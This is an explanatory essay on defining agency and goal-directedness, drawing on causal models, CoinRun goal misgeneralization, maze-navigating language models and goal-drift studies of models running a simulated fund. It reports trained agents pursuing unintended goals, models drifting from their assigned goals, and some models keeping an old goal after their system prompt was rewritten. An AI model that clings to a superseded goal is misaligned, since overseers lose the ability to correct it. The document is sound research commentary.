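Ryan Carey, who works on causal models of agents, commented on the forum post that the definition works well once somebody has divided the variables into object-level ones and mechanisms. Applying it to a physical system requires knowing what counts as the policy, and whether anything that shapes the policy counts as a representation of how actions influence the world. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy. He also asked whether an ant that decides to fight does so because it represents a desire to save its queen, and how accurate its belief about the coming battle has to be to count. He doubted that these questions have right answers, and thought the definition showed how hard it is to identify agents more than how to do it.

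Tom Everitt, who co-wrote the paper, agreed that the definition needs the division but replied that repetition supplies it. The paper's example is a program that chooses repeatedly between slot machines. Its policy in the second round depends on the first round's payout, which depends on the odds. Omitting the first round's choice and payout and merging the two rounds leaves an arrow from the odds to the policy. Mechanisms are then whatever stays fixed within a round but can change between rounds.

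This reply works for the mouse and slot machine examples, which are divided into rounds, but less well for a system that runs continuously. An integral thermostat, for example, turns up its setting when its heater weakens. Whether it has adapted depends on what counts as its policy. If the policy is a rule from the present temperature to a heater setting, it has changed, but if it is a rule from the whole record of past temperatures to a setting, it has not. Ashby's homeostat has the same ambiguity, as Di Paolo noticed about its switch. It meets the causal definition if its wiring is its policy, because it finds new wiring after an operator reverses a connection.

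Everitt answered the question about reflexes by appealing to the creation process. Humans who had evolved under other conditions would have other reflexes, so he treats a spinal reflex as evolution's decision, just as a thermostat's behaviour reflects its designers' decision. On this view, the headless frog that wipes acid off its knee owes its agency to natural selection. Everitt was also interested in what one might call "proper agents", which are agents in themselves. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but an ant probably wouldn't quite qualify. He described his thoughts on this as half-developed.

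He also said that whether the algorithms are practical is almost irrelevant, because the work is mainly meant to clarify concepts. This is a fair defence of the definition, but anyone who wants to know whether a particular machine is an agent still has to answer Carey's questions.

### Keeping the outcome or changing the behaviour

A system meets the invariance criterion if the outcome stays the same after an alteration, and it meets the causal definition if its policy changes. A system can meet either one without the other, although they may seem equivalent because compensation requires a system to do something different.

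Suppose a firm sells a product that costs nothing to make, and customers buy $100 - bP$ units at a price $P$. If $b = 1$, the best price is 50 and the profit is 2,500. If customers become more sensitive to price, so that $b = 2$, the best price is 25 and the profit is 1,250. At a price of 50, the firm would now sell nothing. A firm that cuts its price to 25 changes its policy as the causal definition requires, but if its target was a profit of 2,500, it misses that target.

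| System and alteration | Does the outcome stay the same? | Does the policy change? |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse, after the cheese moves from mostly right to mostly left | Yes, cheese 70% of the time | Yes |
| Firm, after customers become more sensitive to price | No, profit halves | Yes |
| Integral thermostat, after its heater weakens | Yes, 20 degrees | No, if the policy is a rule from all past temperatures |
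| Rock in a pipe, after the pipe widens | No | No |

The firm passes the invariance criterion if we describe its target as "as much profit as possible", but this is the same move as describing the damaged hexapod's target as walking "as fast as this body can go". The causal definition doesn't need this redescription because it never requires success, so it works better for an agent whose world has become worse. The invariance criterion works better for a frozen policy that gets past new obstacles, since such a policy can reach its target by different routes without any change to its rule.

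### A coin at the end of the level

The best known experiment on which goal a trained policy pursues used the video game CoinRun. The character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on randomly generated levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested it on levels with the coin in random places. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

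During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so getting the coin and going right were the same behaviour. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still went to the right-hand end. It therefore fails the invariance criterion if its target is the coin, but passes if its target is the right-hand end, which it reaches even in levels whose obstacles it has never seen. All its training rewards had come from coins. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent's skill carries over to the new levels but the intended goal doesn't.

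Counting coins would have hidden some of the agent's failure to pursue them, since a character running to the right often bumps into the coin. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, reports that a standard trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent jumped up and down forever while the coin lay to its left.

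Langosco and colleagues also made the wall at the end permeable, to test whether the agent was heading right or heading for the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time. The program that had trained it contained two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is coming. But the critic gave its highest estimates next to the wall, and across 950 images, whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to those estimates. So the two parts had learned different targets, and neither was the coin. This fits the analysis in *Discovering Agents*, which treats an actor and its critic as two agents, one with the goal of following the critic's advice and the other with the goal of giving accurate advice.

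Three further experiments distinguished between other pairs of descriptions of an agent's target. Simulated mice that had always found cheese in the upper right corner of a maze still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. An agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. In a third game, the agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless.

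Varying the training levels helps a great deal. When 2 per cent of them had randomly placed coins, the CoinRun agent went for the coin much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could also find coins anywhere else. In the maze, though, the mouse kept relying on location until the cheese could appear across quite a large region in training.

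Langosco and colleagues took their definition of goal-directedness from a method that compares two explanations of a path, an agent trying to reach some square and a device following a rule with no goal. In a small grid, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy was an agent when it reliably walked to where the goal had been during training. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random everywhere else. Kenton and colleagues object that such a method considers only what a system actually does, so it could classify the rock in the pipe as an agent.

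The CoinRun agent therefore counts as an agent on only one of these accounts. It compensates for new obstacles but can't adapt to a change in what its own actions do. If someone rewired the controls so that "right" moved the character left, the frozen policy would presumably keep pressing "right" and make no progress, like Hershberger's chicks chasing their food.

### Language models in a grid

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, is harder to classify. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are usually fixed while people use it, but it can read instructions and results as it runs. If it reads that a tool now does the opposite of what it did before, it may well use the tool differently. Whether its policy has adapted depends on whether "policy" means the weights or what the model will do from now on. By Everitt's reasoning about humans, a model that adapts without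 retraining could arguably count as a proper agent.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, in grids with walls. The model saw the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time towards a goal square. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 and from open floors to dense mazes. For every size and density, the researchers ran 10 attempts on each of 10 grids. The model's moves became less accurate as the grids got larger and the walls denser.

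The researchers then reflected, rotated or transposed the grids, or swapped the start with the goal. These changes leave the difficulty the same but would defeat a model that repeated its earlier moves. None of them made a statistically significant difference. This is good evidence of invariance, but only for one target in one small world.

The results were less clear-cut when the researchers added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards it. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key 67.3 per cent of the time, when an unbiased choice would give about half. It reached the goal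 in 71.4 per cent of runs with the key and 75.5 per cent without it, but with only about 100 pairs of runs, this gap could be due to chance. The agent trained with too many chests was similarly drawn to keys, but here the key distracted the model without replacing its goal.

A system may fail to reach a goal only because it lacks the ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore defines goal-directedness by how fully a model uses its abilities, which are inferred from its performance on subtasks. Suppose a model has to estimate a length and each measurement has a typical error of 3 centimetres. Averaging nine measurements would reduce this to 1 centimetre. If the model can measure and average but stops after one measurement, it isn't fully using its abilities. The invariance criterion doesn't correct for ability, so it can't distinguish an agent that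 gave up from one that was unable to reach the goal.

Arghal and colleagues also trained small programs, called probes, to predict facts about the grid from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map with approximate positions for the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. This is the sort of inner representation of an endpoint that Okasha wanted and that the marble lacks. A probe can pick up information that the model doesn't use, so the consistency between the map and the moves matters more than the map alone. After the model had reasoned about its move, the map became less clear and the model's internal activity mostly reflected the next step.

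### Language models at a hedge fund

Goal drift is a language model's gradual departure from the goal it started with. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured this by having models run a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which gives a model its initial instructions, said either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. The two goals were incompatible in the simulation, so every purchase showed which one the model was pursuing. Each quarter the model received prices and news, along with messages that pushed it towards the other goal, such as emails from unhappy investors. None of the messages directly told it to change its goal.

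They gave each model a score from 0, for no drift, to 1. If a model put 80 per cent of its budget into stocks that suited its goal without pressure, and 60 per cent under pressure, it scored 0.2. When the prompt simply stated that the goal was profit, the four models, all from 2024, scored between 0.51 and 0.93. With emissions as the goal, the models scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Adding a firm reminder that this was their only goal cut the drift significantly.

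Resisting the emails is weak evidence of agency, though, because an email doesn't change what buying a stock does. A model that kept buying the same sort of stock would stay on target without adjusting anything. Arike and colleagues similarly suggest that models can hold to a goal by copying their own earlier responses.

In a harder test, the prompt told the model to pursue profit for a while as a step towards cutting emissions, and then to pursue emissions cuts directly. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of chasing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best. In 240 runs it never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, even when the profit phase had lasted 64 quarters, though in the hardest conditions it was slightly slow to sell those it already held. All the models were worse at selling old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

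To find out why models drift, the researchers replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one meaningless word fragment. Most of the drift disappeared, so length alone doesn't explain it. They then kept the incoming messages but replaced the model's own replies with random strings, and drift increased with the number of these replies. This suggests that models copy the pattern of their own past behaviour, although most of the correlations supporting this weren't statistically significant. The behaviour is somewhat like that of a rat that, after long practice, keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants.

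Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. They measured the state of the portfolio at each step, so a model that strayed could return to zero:

$$\text{drift} = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{\text{money in the right stocks} - \text{money in the wrong stocks}}{\text{total budget}}.$$

A fund with 80 per cent of its money in the right stocks and 20 per cent in the wrong ones scores 0.2. Over 30 quarters of pressure to pursue the other goal, every model except GPT-4o-mini stayed at or near zero.

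They then let GPT-4o-mini run the fund for 30 quarters, during which it drifted from the goal, and gave its whole record to a newer model, which ran the fund for the next ten. This is a change of state, because the new model's weights and the simulation's rules are the usual ones and only the starting point is unusual. Several models that had kept to the goal on their own did not return to it. Qwen3-235B and Gemini-2.5-Flash generally increased the drift. Versions that reason at length before acting resisted the drift better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the goal consistently.

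In another test, Menon and colleagues let a model maximise profit for 15 quarters and then rewrote its system prompt so that the goal was to minimise emissions. In a third, they put a user message directly after the system prompt, instructing the model to pursue the opposite goal.

| Model | Takes over GPT-4o-mini's drifting fund | System prompt changes to the opposite goal | User message contradicts the system prompt |
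|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Return to the goal | Switch | Follow the system prompt in every run |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Adopts the drift | Switches | Rarely follows the system prompt |
| Qwen3-235B | Adopts the drift | Keeps the old goal | Next best after the GPT models |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | Drifts to some extent | Keeps the old goal | Rarely follows the system prompt |

The models that keep the old goal pose a problem for the invariance criterion. Qwen3-235B and Claude-Sonnet-4.5 kept pursuing profit after someone replaced the instruction that set that goal. If the target is profit, this seems like strong invariance. But the system prompt works like the dial on a thermostat, and a thermostat that kept holding 20 degrees after someone turned the dial to 22 would be stuck. The version of Claude-Sonnet-4.5 that reasons before acting did switch to the new goal.

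How often a model followed the system prompt over the user didn't predict how well it resisted drift. Qwen3-235B did so more often than Gemini-2.5-Flash, but kept the old goal when the system prompt itself changed. Some of the apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini left money in the wrong stocks until the prompt explicitly stated that the budget included stocks the fund already held, and then it consistently reached the goal. The target therefore has to be clear to the system being tested as well as to the tester.

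These results come from one simulated fund, with 10 runs per condition, and from models that date from 2025 or earlier. Menon and colleagues also tested a hospital emergency room setting, where a model had to put insured patients first while messages and deaths pushed it to treat the sickest first. They found that the effect of another model's record depended heavily on the setting. Many people would also want a model to abandon the emergency room goal, so keeping it would be a strange thing to count in the model's favour.

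In all the fund experiments, the goal came from the prompt, so the researchers knew what to look for. The CoinRun agent acquired its goal in training, and its trainers discovered that goal only by moving the coin. Arike and colleagues recommend testing whether language models also drift from goals they acquired in training. Such a test would first have to identify those goals, using a change like moving the coin.
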